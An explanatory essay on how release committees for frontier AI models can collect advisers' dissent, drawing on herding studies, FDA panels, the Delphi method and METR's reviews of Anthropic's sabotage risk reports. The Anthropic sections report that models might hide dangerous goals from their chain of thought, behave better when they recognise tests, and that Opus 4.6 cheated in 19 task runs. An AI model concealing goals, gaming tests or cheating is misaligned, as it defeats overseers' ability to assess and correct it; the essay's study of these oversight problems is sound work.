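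Later work suggests that people don't follow each other as readily as the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from 13 experiments on this kind of learning and found that participants typically went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. They lost money by being stubborn, but a speaker who sticks to her own evidence helps the people after her learn what it was.

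### When the chair speaks first

Both kinds of influence are stronger when the opinion comes from the chair. The chair often knows more than any one adviser about what the rest of the company thinks, and may affect that adviser's chances of promotion. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group also decides the group's position, so a member may see little point in arguing after the chair has taken a side.

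A chair can also discourage disagreement just by talking a lot. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick reported three experiments on teams. They made some leaders feel powerful, for example by asking them to write about a time when they had power over others. These leaders talked more. Their team members found them less open and communicated less freely, and the teams performed worse. The effect depended on the leader having a formal position, and it largely disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that every member might have something to contribute.

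A company could easily give its chair the same reminder, but the experiments don't show how well it would work there. A short writing exercise is a weak substitute for years of running a department, and other researchers have had mixed results when repeating such exercises.

#### Kennedy's absences in the missile crisis

President Kennedy dealt with the problem in October 1962 by staying away from some of his advisers' meetings. After learning on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, he assembled a group that became known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. During the first week it met several times without him while he kept up his public schedule, including campaign trips.

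Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) that the president stayed away from these meetings to avoid attracting attention or inhibiting the discussion. Robert Kennedy thought this was wise, because even strong people often tell a president what they think he wants to hear. In his account, the members spoke as equals and divided into smaller groups, which wrote papers on a blockade and an air strike and then criticised each other's work. Irving Janis treated the episode as an example of how a group that included many of the people involved in the Bay of Pigs decision could avoid groupthink.

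President Kennedy secretly recorded his White House meetings during the crisis, and most of the recordings became public in the 1980s and 1990s. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, compared them with the participants' accounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012). He concluded that *Thirteen Days* is unreliable, especially about its author, who favoured force far more than he later admitted. The book is therefore also weaker evidence that the president's absence helped. The recordings can't be used to check this, because the ExComm's first-week meetings without the president were mostly at the State Department, where he had no recording system.

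The tapes do show that several advisers disagreed with Kennedy to his face. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told him that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The recorder kept running after Kennedy left the room, and General Shoup told LeMay approvingly that LeMay had pulled the rug out from under the president. On 27 October Kennedy argued repeatedly for considering a trade of American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, and most of his advisers opposed it. He and a smaller group then agreed to make a secret offer, and he did not tell the rest of the ExComm.

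Kennedy had also revealed an early preference, seeming to assume on the first day that the United States would at least bomb the missile sites, but within a week he had chosen a blockade. His willingness to change his mind, and the several days he had to do so, may have mattered as much as the meetings he missed. Discussion may still be franker when the chair leaves the room, but the missile crisis is weak evidence for that.

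### Whether junior experts should speak first

Another way to protect advisers from their superiors' opinions is to let the most junior speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen recount in *Information aggregation in debate* (2001) that the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, began with the lesser judges in capital cases. At the US Supreme Court, by contrast, the chief justice speaks first and the others follow in descending order of seniority. The justices used to vote afterwards starting with the most junior, reportedly to protect newer justices from pressure.

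Ottaviani and Sørensen used a mathematical model to work out the best order for experts to speak in. Each expert has one piece of evidence pointing to yes or no, and everybody knows how reliable each expert is. They speak once each, and outsiders later judge them by whether they were right. An expert whose evidence conflicts with a much stronger case from the others will conclude that her own evidence is probably misleading. She wants to look well informed, so she agrees with them.

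If the best expert speaks first, the others are afraid to contradict her and the committee loses their evidence, even if together they know more than she does. With two experts and no initial leaning, this does no harm, because the weaker expert's evidence could not outweigh the better one's. If the committee already leans towards one answer, putting the better expert first can improve decisions, because a weaker expert who spoke first might repeat that answer regardless of the evidence. With four experts, starting with the weakest may avoid the loss of evidence, but it can also fail.

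Suppose four experts, A to D, are right 62.5, 64.3, 73.5 and 83.3 per cent of the time. As odds, these are 5 to 3, 9 to 5, 25 to 9 and 5 to 1, and the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply. The committee starts with no opinion either way. A, B and C each have evidence that a model is dangerous, while D, the best expert, has evidence that it is safe. Together, the evidence favours danger by 5 to 3.

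If the experts speak in order of increasing ability, the discussion goes as follows:

1. A and B both say the model is dangerous, which makes the odds of danger 3 to 1.
2. C says the same. She would have done so even if her own evidence had pointed to safety, because it is worth slightly less than 3 to 1. The others therefore learn nothing from her.
3. D says the model is safe. The odds of danger fall to 3 to 5, and the committee wrongly concludes that the model is probably safe.

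Letting D speak before C solves the problem. The odds of danger are then 3 to 5 when C speaks, so her evidence can change the decision and she has a reason to report it honestly. Her report then returns the odds to 5 to 3.

No speaking order works for every committee. If five experts are almost equally good, the first two to speak, if they agree, outweigh each later speaker individually, even when the last three all have evidence against them. Ottaviani and Sørensen found cases in which a committee makes worse decisions after one member becomes better informed, because her opinion then suppresses another member's. Using a somewhat different model with two experts, the thesis *Information aggregation and the order of speech* finds that it is generally better for the senior expert to speak first than the junior, and better still to let the experts choose when to speak.

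These models rank experts by how often they are right about the question, which may differ from their rank in the company. A junior biologist may be the best judge of a biology test. If she speaks first because her title is junior, less informed colleagues may follow her, which is the problem that junior-first order was supposed to prevent. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) also reports an experiment in which hearing expert opinions could be "a double-edged sword" for a group. The expert's view is useful, but the other members may stop using their own information once they hear it.

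### How the FDA's panels changed when they voted at once

The best field evidence comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These panels of outside experts vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe, but the FDA makes the final decision. Until 2007, the members voted aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they voted. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote, Dr Katona, told the chair, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

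The panels now vote simultaneously, usually by electronic button. According to their transcripts, they switched on 1 August 2007, although Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) described the switch as a proposal that November. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that chairs ask all members for their views before the vote and read out each member's name and vote soon afterwards. The agency generally rejects secret ballots because it wants the public to know what each expert thinks.

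Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. The panels were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously. The difference alone doesn't prove that members copied each other, because the simultaneous votes came later and those questions might have been harder. So they built a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own evidence, while others also consider the votes before theirs.

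They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account and that 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning votes that would have gone the other way if the member had not seen the earlier ones. With about 13 votes per question, that is slightly more than one herd vote per question.

One such vote can turn a split panel into a unanimous one. In one of Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding at this rate raised the share of unanimous results from 9 to 25 per cent. Decision-makers may rely on that apparent agreement. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA follows 97.4 per cent of unanimous recommendations and 81.8 per cent of majority ones. However, the unanimous cases are probably also clearer.

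Temporary members were more likely than regular members to consider earlier votes (an estimated 55 per cent compared with 38 per cent). A release committee that invites an outside specialist for a single launch should therefore be especially careful to get her opinion before she hears the regular members.

Nobody can observe a herd vote directly, so the 9 per cent figure depends on the model. Newham and Midjord use the simultaneous votes to estimate how members would have voted without seeing each other's choices. That estimate may be unreliable if the discussions before the vote also changed in 2007.

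*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares the transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and finds that panels covered a wider range of topics after the switch. The researchers measured this by how widely the words in each transcript varied in meaning. The broader discussions accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect of the voting method was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers argue that a member who can't watch her colleagues vote has to find out beforehand what they think. Consistent with this, members asked each other more questions by name, and speaking time became more equal. Some of the agreement that Newham and Midjord attribute to herding during the vote may therefore have come from narrower discussions before it.

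The same study gives some evidence that decisions improved. Among drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved, 6 of 70 from the earlier period later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 from the later period. Of those approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious warning, 14 of 43 from the earlier period eventually received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period. The panels recommended 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

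The evidence on drug safety is weaker than the evidence on unanimity. The difference in withdrawals was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each drug's time on sale and other factors. All the panels switched together, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in those years. The researchers adjusted for the conflicts they could measure, but something other than the switch may have improved the decisions.

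Committees that vote simultaneously still need discussion. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modelled the FDA's panels from 2007 to 2020 and estimated that cutting deliberation time would generally make the panels' recommendations much less accurate.

### Choosing an order for a release committee

A chair has at least four ways to limit the spread of early opinions. No study has compared them on a release committee, so the table combines the evidence above with inference.

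| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chair speaks last | Advisers don't hear the chair's view before giving their own. | They still hear each other, and may guess the chair's view from earlier conversations or from how the chair puts the question. |
| The chair leaves for part of the meeting | Advisers who fear the chair can speak more freely. | The chair misses the arguments, and another senior person may take over. |
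| Junior members speak first | Their views come out before a superior can suppress them. | Two early speakers who agree can silence a better-informed third. |
| Advisers submit sealed views first | Nobody's first judgment depends on what the others have said. | It doesn't correct errors in shared evidence, and an adviser may still fear what happens when the chair opens her answer. |

Collecting sealed views is the most direct way to counter herding, but the views can be much less useful if members are asked only for a yes or no. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that collecting opinions simultaneously works well when experts beforehand think both answers about equally likely, but may fail when they strongly expect one of them. Release committee members will often expect a model to be safe because most earlier models were.

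Suppose five advisers each start out 80 per cent confident that a model is safe, and each then sees a separate warning sign from a test that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each adviser's confidence falls to about 63 per cent. If the chair asks whether the model is more likely safe than not, all five will write "yes", yet the five warnings together would reduce the probability that the model is safe to about 5 per cent. If the advisers gave probabilities, the chair would see that their confidence had fallen. If they also described what they had seen, the chair could learn that there were five separate warnings.

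These arrangements also work together. Before the meeting, each adviser submits a probability and her main reason, and the chair reveals all the answers at once. The adviser furthest from the rest speaks first, and the chair asks questions without taking a side. At the end, all the advisers give their final judgments at the same time and under their own names, as the FDA's panels do. Only then does the chair give an opinion. An adviser who fears for her job may still hold back because her name is on the answer, but she forms her original judgment and submits it before she hears from her four colleagues.

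No AI company appears to have published the order in which members of its release committee speak, or whether the chair speaks last. Neither OpenAI's Appendix B nor Anthropic's policy sets a speaking order. Outsiders have been able to study the FDA's panels because the agency publishes their transcripts and votes. An AI company could allow similar study without releasing confidential test results by reporting how often its advisers were unanimous and how often their final judgments differed from the ones they gave before the meeting.

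## Written reviews compared with discussion in a meeting

If advisers comment in writing, nobody has to speak first. But somebody has to draft the document they comment on, and somebody usually summarizes their comments for the decider. A chair who does both can have more control over a written review than over a meeting. At a meeting, the other advisers would at least hear a biosecurity adviser object that the biology tests were too easy. If she emails the same objection to the chair, the others may never learn of it, and the decider may read only that the chair received "minor comments on testing".

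Whether a written procedure brings out disagreement therefore depends on who drafts the document, who may comment, who summarises the comments, who sees the originals and what happens when somebody misses the deadline.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups tend to talk about what all their members already know, even when nobody is afraid to speak. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had more good points than the others. When every member received all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member saw only a few of the best candidate's good points and a few of a rival's bad points. Together the four members still had all the information, but fewer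 than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts favour one option when the group combines them, but each member's share of the facts favours another. Probability partly explains why facts known to only one member are less likely to come up. Suppose each of five advisers has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. A fact that all five know has an 83 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^5), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows.

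Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared information made better decisions. Communicating by computer rather than face to face affected neither how much unshared information came out nor the quality of the decision. Moving an open discussion from a meeting room to a chat channel is therefore unlikely to bring out more information. A written procedure is more likely to help if it asks each adviser separately what she knows that the report leaves out.

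Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that people who had formed a preference from partial information often kept it even after seeing all the facts, because they gave more weight to those that supported it. A decider who reads the chair's recommendation before the advisers' comments could make the same mistake.

Disagreement itself seems to help. In a 2006 experiment with 135 three-person groups, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved a hidden profile. Groups that started with different preferences did better, even when nobody's first choice was right, mainly because they discussed the case more intensely. This is another reason to collect written views before a meeting, so that the committee can spend its time together on the points in dispute.

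These experiments used tasks with a known best answer, and the researchers distributed the facts to mislead each member. Release committees are not set up that way, but specialists from different fields will still know different things.

### The Delphi method

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a written alternative to meetings in the 1950s. In the Delphi method, a coordinator collects expert opinions in several rounds:

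1. Each expert answers the same questions privately.
2. The coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. It usually gives the median and the range, and sometimes the experts' reasons.
3. The experts revise their answers or keep them, and the coordinator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much.
4. The median or average of the last round becomes the group's answer.

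In an early test that Dalkey and Helmer reported in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360, but nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies with checkable answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. This is moderately good evidence for Delphi, although many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions. Fred Woudenberg's earlier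 review (1991) found no clear advantage in accuracy and attributed much of the consensus to pressure to conform. An expert can feel this pressure even when the answers are anonymous, because the summary of the group's answers shows her that hers is far from the rest.

A purely numerical summary can also hide a lone dissent. Suppose five advisers put the chance of serious harm at 1, 1, 1, 2 and 40 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, and it would still be 1 per cent if the last adviser had written 2. She may know something the other four don't, but they can't learn it from the median. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who received the others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

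The coordinator of a Delphi study has a lot of power. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant used the method around 1970 to ask several hundred people about the goals of a school of education. As a test, they falsely reported that participants had rated one unpopular goal highly. In the next round, people rated it well above average. Cyphert and Gant concluded that the method could shape opinions as well as collect them. A chair who writes the summaries for a release committee could have a similar effect without lying, for instance by describing a serious objection as a request for clarification.

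Anonymity also works less well on a small committee. If there is only one biologist, everyone will know who wrote the comment about pathogens. If the comment does stay anonymous, the other members won't know that it came from the person best qualified to make it.

### A European rule that counts silence as agreement

The European Union has a written procedure whose rules openly favor the drafter. Before the European Commission adopts many of its detailed rules, it must consult a committee of member state representatives. A Commission official chairs the committee without a vote and submits the Commission's draft. Under Article 3(5) of Regulation 182/2011, the chair may in justified cases ask for the committee's opinion in writing, and sets the deadline. A member who has neither opposed the draft nor explicitly abstained by then is regarded as having tacitly agreed to it.

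If ten of the 27 member states reply in favour of a draft and the other 17 don't reply, the ten replies alone are not enough for a favourable opinion under the stricter of the regulation's two procedures, which requires at least 15 states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. But Article 3(5) treats states that don't reply as agreeing, so all 27 count in favour, even if some ministries studied the draft for a week and others overlooked the e-mail.

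As a safeguard, any member can ask before the deadline for the written procedure to end. The chair must then convene a meeting within a reasonable time, unless the law that the draft implements provides otherwise. This doesn't help members who never open the message, but those who do can make the request without majority support, even if they have only a suspicion.

Tacit consent makes some sense for a committee of 27 governments that approves many routine measures, because a few inattentive members could otherwise hold everything up. It makes much less sense for five or ten people deciding about a frontier model. A release committee could let members demand a meeting without treating silence as consent. If the biosecurity adviser missed the deadline, the chair would have to contact her or tell the decider that nobody had reviewed the biology results.

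The drafter also has the advantage of choosing which subjects to cover, which no rule about silence can remove. Reviewers usually comment sentence by sentence, and it is easier to dispute a sentence than to notice a missing subject. Anthropic's reviews of its own risk assessments show how far a careful reviewer can overcome this difficulty.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In August 2025 Anthropic completed the main draft of a report on sabotage risk, the risk that one of its models, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Samuel Bowman and three colleagues wrote the report, which dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed the report in writing.

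In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the head of the internal team calls the team a "second line of defense". Other staff test the models and build the safeguards, and the team then looks for flaws in their work. Its feedback is meant to inform the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. For the pilot, the team had the same information as the report's authors, checked the facts and wrote a critique. One of those authors recounted in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

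METR also accepted the conclusion but disputed part of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so signs of a dangerous goal would probably have appeared in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) replied that concealing a goal may not be a complex task. Training could have taught the model not to write such thoughts down, so it might show very few signs of them. For similar reasons, the reviewers thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised that it was being tested. They also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning the training data of later models.

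#### What METR's questions revealed

The review's most useful result came from a follow-up question. METR had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, so their absence from the chain of thought is weak evidence that the model has none. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may have been more than negligible.

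Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in the final report that there had been "internal miscommunications" about the subject, which became clear only through METR's questions. This resembles a hidden profile, since the correct information was apparently somewhere in the company but had not reached the people who needed it. Anthropic revised parts of the report. It had already moved away from this kind of pressure in newer models, and it said that working with METR had sped up some of its changes.

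METR's questions in 2025 corrected a misunderstanding between people, but they could not prevent a later bug. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function, the part of training that scores a model's output. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A reviewer who asks about a bug that nobody has noticed will get a sincere but wrong answer. An outside reader was therefore too optimistic in writing, in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, that the 2025 episode proved the system works.

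METR tried to check Anthropic's answers against what individual employees believed. It asked to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is unlikely to reveal a mistake in another team.

#### Publishing without consensus

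An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original ones. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they largely agreed with both reviews and had substantially revised their account of the threats. They did not accept every concern, but thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They published anyway because the issue was timely and they did not want to wait for agreement on "potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions".

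Publishing both reviews alongside the report was a reasonable way to handle dissent. Readers could see what remained in dispute, and the reviewers did not have to soften their objections to reach an agreed text. If the authors had insisted on consensus, one stubborn reviewer could have delayed the report indefinitely, or the authors could have pressed the reviewers until they gave in.

The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review shortly after METR began its own, so METR did not form all its opinions independently.

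The reviews also came too late to affect the release. Anthropic had launched Opus 4 in May 2025, METR officially began its review on 20 August, and all three documents appeared on 28 October. Anthropic intended the exercise as practice for more dangerous models, and its policy did not require the report for Opus 4. Closer to the release decision, the stress-testing team had written an internal review of the evidence that Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. Anthropic shared this review with METR but did not include it in the published report.

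### METR's disagreements about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 for a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR again agreed with the conclusion, but had more serious doubts about the argument for it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects mainly to Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tested whether the model had dangerous goals. It warns that the model may have recognised many of the artificial test scenarios and behaved better in them than it otherwise would. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it did not use identical methods to detect cheating in the two models.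 The assessment might also have missed other cases, some of them worse.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could soon replace a junior researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question or felt pressure to change their minds. A reader who sees only the final count doesn't know that anyone disagreed, and so can't consider either possibility.

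METR's review format made its disagreement much clearer than a vote would have. METR gave each main claim separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. It marked the overall conclusion "agree", but it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals. If Anthropic had asked only whether METR accepted the conclusion, METR would have said yes in both 2025 and 2026, even though it had become less satisfied with the evidence. The separate rating for information also gave METR a place to point out what was missing, which helps counter the drafter's advantage.

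METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March. The revision resolved two of the eight issues METR had marked as significant, along with six minor ones. One of the two was that Anthropic had traced misalignment mainly to one stage of training, when it could also arise in others. The objections to the alignment assessment remained. The written exchange improved the text, but resolving the largest disagreement would have required new experiments, such as a study of how often the model recognises tests and how its behaviour changes when it does.

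#### Evidence from a model already on sale

METR received the report on 11 February, when Opus 4.6 was already available to the public. It eventually agreed, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company therefore can't use a favourable review written after release as evidence that an earlier review would have been equally favourable.

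The delay did give METR time to ask more than two dozen questions and read the answers. Some answers changed its assessment in ways that the public report does not explain. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities but more inclined to suspect undetected errors in the other experiments. METR labelled the issues it had dropped or downgraded because of private information, so readers can at least see where they have to rely on its judgment.

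Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the whole review, but did not use it. The only redaction was to one minor issue, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to be tactful. METR has since obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of several developers in which the companies had no right to approve the published text. METR acknowledged, however, that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

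### The Risk Reports of February and August 2026

METR next reviewed a section of the Risk Report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 under its new policy. The section argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew partly on evidence from METR's previous review, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to METR's questions. The updated review came out on 8 May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6, so it too could affect only the text and later decisions.

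As before, Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR wrote one review of the original text and another of the planned changes. In its announcement, METR (2026) advised readers to refer to the first, because it assessed the report as METR had originally received it. Keeping a separate review of the original text is good practice for any written review. If reviewers instead update a single review each time the drafters fix something, the final review will make the first draft look better than it was, and readers will not be able to tell how much the reviewers contributed.

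The August 2026 Risk Report had less outside scrutiny. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covered events up to 15 July, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not. He thought it should at least request one next time.

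The report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI system. According to Mowshowitz, this review raised the concern that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on the measurements. He shared this concern and wrote that Anthropic had largely dismissed it. An AI reviewer can read 186 pages quickly and has no career to protect. But Anthropic trained Claude and chose what to show it, and Claude may have the same blind spots as the models under review. It can supplement the human reviewers, but neither its objections nor its approval should count as an independent outside opinion.

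Mowshowitz also disputed a central part of Anthropic's argument, that the company would probably notice if its models misbehaved on a large scale. Anthropic had recently run an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. By his account, the company discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Someone who had only commented on an earlier draft could not have raised this without already knowing about it. For written reviews, reviewers therefore need access to staff and raw records as well as the draft.

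The main public models the report covered were already in use by August. Anthropic attributed the higher risk rating to greater uncertainty, and no published source links it to a reviewer's objection. None of the reviews from 2025 and 2026 described here is known to have delayed or changed a release. They led to better reports and, after the pilot, contributed to changes in how Anthropic trains its models. An adviser who wants to influence a launch needs a written review that is finished before it.

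### The same procedure with two kinds of summary

A release committee could run such a review in about a week:

1. The staff who ran the tests send their report to five advisers on Monday.
2. By Thursday noon, each adviser writes up to one page. She states whether she agrees with the conclusion, gives her main reason, and adds any important fact from her field that the report omits. She doesn't see the other comments before the deadline.
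3. A missed deadline counts as no answer, and any adviser can ask for a meeting.
4. The drafters reply to the comments in writing by Friday evening.
5. The chair writes a one-page summary of the comments and replies over the weekend.
6. The decider receives the report and the chair's summary on Monday and decides on Wednesday.

In version A, the decider receives the summary instead of the advisers' five comments. In version B, the decider receives both the summary and the full comments. The two versions are otherwise identical.

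Suppose four advisers support the release. The biosecurity adviser writes that the tests measured textbook knowledge and that the model may still give practical help in a laboratory. She wants a two-week laboratory study before she supports the release. The drafters reply that the company has used the same tests for earlier models. The chair summarises: "Advisers broadly support release. One suggested further biology testing, which the team will consider."

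Every word of this summary is defensible, like the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" in 1961. In version A, the decider would probably take the extra testing for an optional improvement. The decider wouldn't learn that the adviser opposes launching without it, that the testing would take only two weeks, or that the drafters never answered her point. In version B, the decider can find all this on one page. The chair also has a reason to write a more accurate summary, knowing that the decider can compare it with the originals.

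Version B has some drawbacks. The decider has five more pages to read and may read only the summary. Advisers may also write more cautiously if they know the chief executive will see their exact words. The chair can reduce the first problem by starting the summary with a list of the advisers who do not support the release and the page where each explains why. If five pages are still too many, the committee can limit each adviser to half a page. The biosecurity adviser would then have to leave something out, but she would decide what.

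## Votes, vetoes and overrides

A decider who has read every adviser's comments can still go ahead against them. Suppose four advisers support a release and the biosecurity adviser opposes it until the company has run a two-week laboratory study. What happens next depends on the decision rule:

- If a single decider has the final say, that person weighs the five opinions and may release the model anyway.
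- If the majority decides, the company releases the model by four votes to one.
- If the committee needs a consensus to release, the model waits until she changes her mind or the others agree to the study.
- If she holds a veto, the model waits for the study even if nobody else sees the point of it.

Many organisations combine these rules, as the FDA does when its panels vote and the agency then decides.

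### How many objections should stop a release

In this example, a committee has five experts, who each independently object to an unsafe model with probability 0.6 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. The chance that at least two object to an unsafe model is 1 − 0.4^5 − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4 ≈ 0.913, and the other figures follow the same way. The last two columns of the table assume that in half of all cases the five experts rely on the same piece of evidence, so that they all object or none of them does.

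| Objections needed to block | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked | Unsafe blocked, shared evidence | Safe blocked, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (consensus to release) | 99.0% | 41.0% | 79.5% | 25.5% |
| Two | 91.3% | 8.1% | 75.6% | 9.1% |
| Three (majority) | 68.3% | 0.9% | 64.1% | 5.4% |
| Five (consensus to block) | 7.8% | under 0.1% | 33.9% | 5.0% |

"Consensus" appears twice because a committee may need it either to release a model or to block one.

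The best rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how the harm of releasing an unsafe model compares with that of blocking a safe one. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe and the experts' evidence is independent. Out of 100 models, the two-objection rule releases about 0.9 unsafe ones and blocks 7.3 safe ones, while the one-objection rule releases only 0.1 unsafe ones but blocks 36.9 safe ones. The one-objection rule therefore prevents about 0.77 more unsafe releases but adds 29.5 needless blocks, which is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than about 38 times as much harm as a needless block. By the same calculation, the two-objection rule is better than a majority rule if an unsafe release does more than about three times as much harm.

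If releasing an unsafe model is a thousand times as bad as holding back a safe one, none of these rules is strict enough. Even when none of the five experts objects, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.19 per cent, nearly twice the 0.1 per cent that would justify holding it back. The company would need better tests or a more limited release.

Unanimity is even less reassuring in the version with shared evidence, where the chance that a model is unsafe when nobody objects rises from 0.19 per cent to about 3 per cent. The cost ratios at which one rule becomes better than another happen to stay the same, but the one-objection rule now misses a fifth of the unsafe models.

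### Why advisers vote differently under a unanimity rule

These figures assume that experts object equally often under every rule. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why a rational juror's willingness to dissent might depend on the rule. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty, and if they do, they probably have evidence of guilt. She may therefore vote guilty even though her own evidence suggests innocence. If every juror reasons this way, a unanimous verdict becomes much less informative. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded that a unanimity rule can convict more innocent people than a majority rule, and that a larger jury does not remove the problem.

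An adviser faces the same choice when a release requires unanimous approval. Suppose again that one model in ten is unsafe, and that an unsafe release costs five times as much as a needless block. The committee should then hold back any model with more than a one-in-six chance of being unsafe. An adviser who has seen a warning sign reasons as follows:

1. Her objection makes a difference only if the other four approve.
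2. If those four are voting honestly, the chance that the model is unsafe is only about 2.5 per cent despite her warning sign, so she should approve.
3. But if the others are also ignoring their warning signs, their approval tells her nothing. The chance is then 40 per cent, so she should object.

Neither always objecting nor always approving works if everyone does it. In the model's solution, advisers who see a warning sign object about 49 per cent of the time, and none can do better by changing her behaviour. The committee then blocks 82.8 per cent of unsafe AI models and 22.4 per cent of safe ones. Requiring two objections instead of one gives better results on both counts. Honest voting is then the best policy, given how the model weighs the two kinds of error, and the committee blocks 91.3 per cent of unsafe AI models and 8.1 per cent of safe ones.

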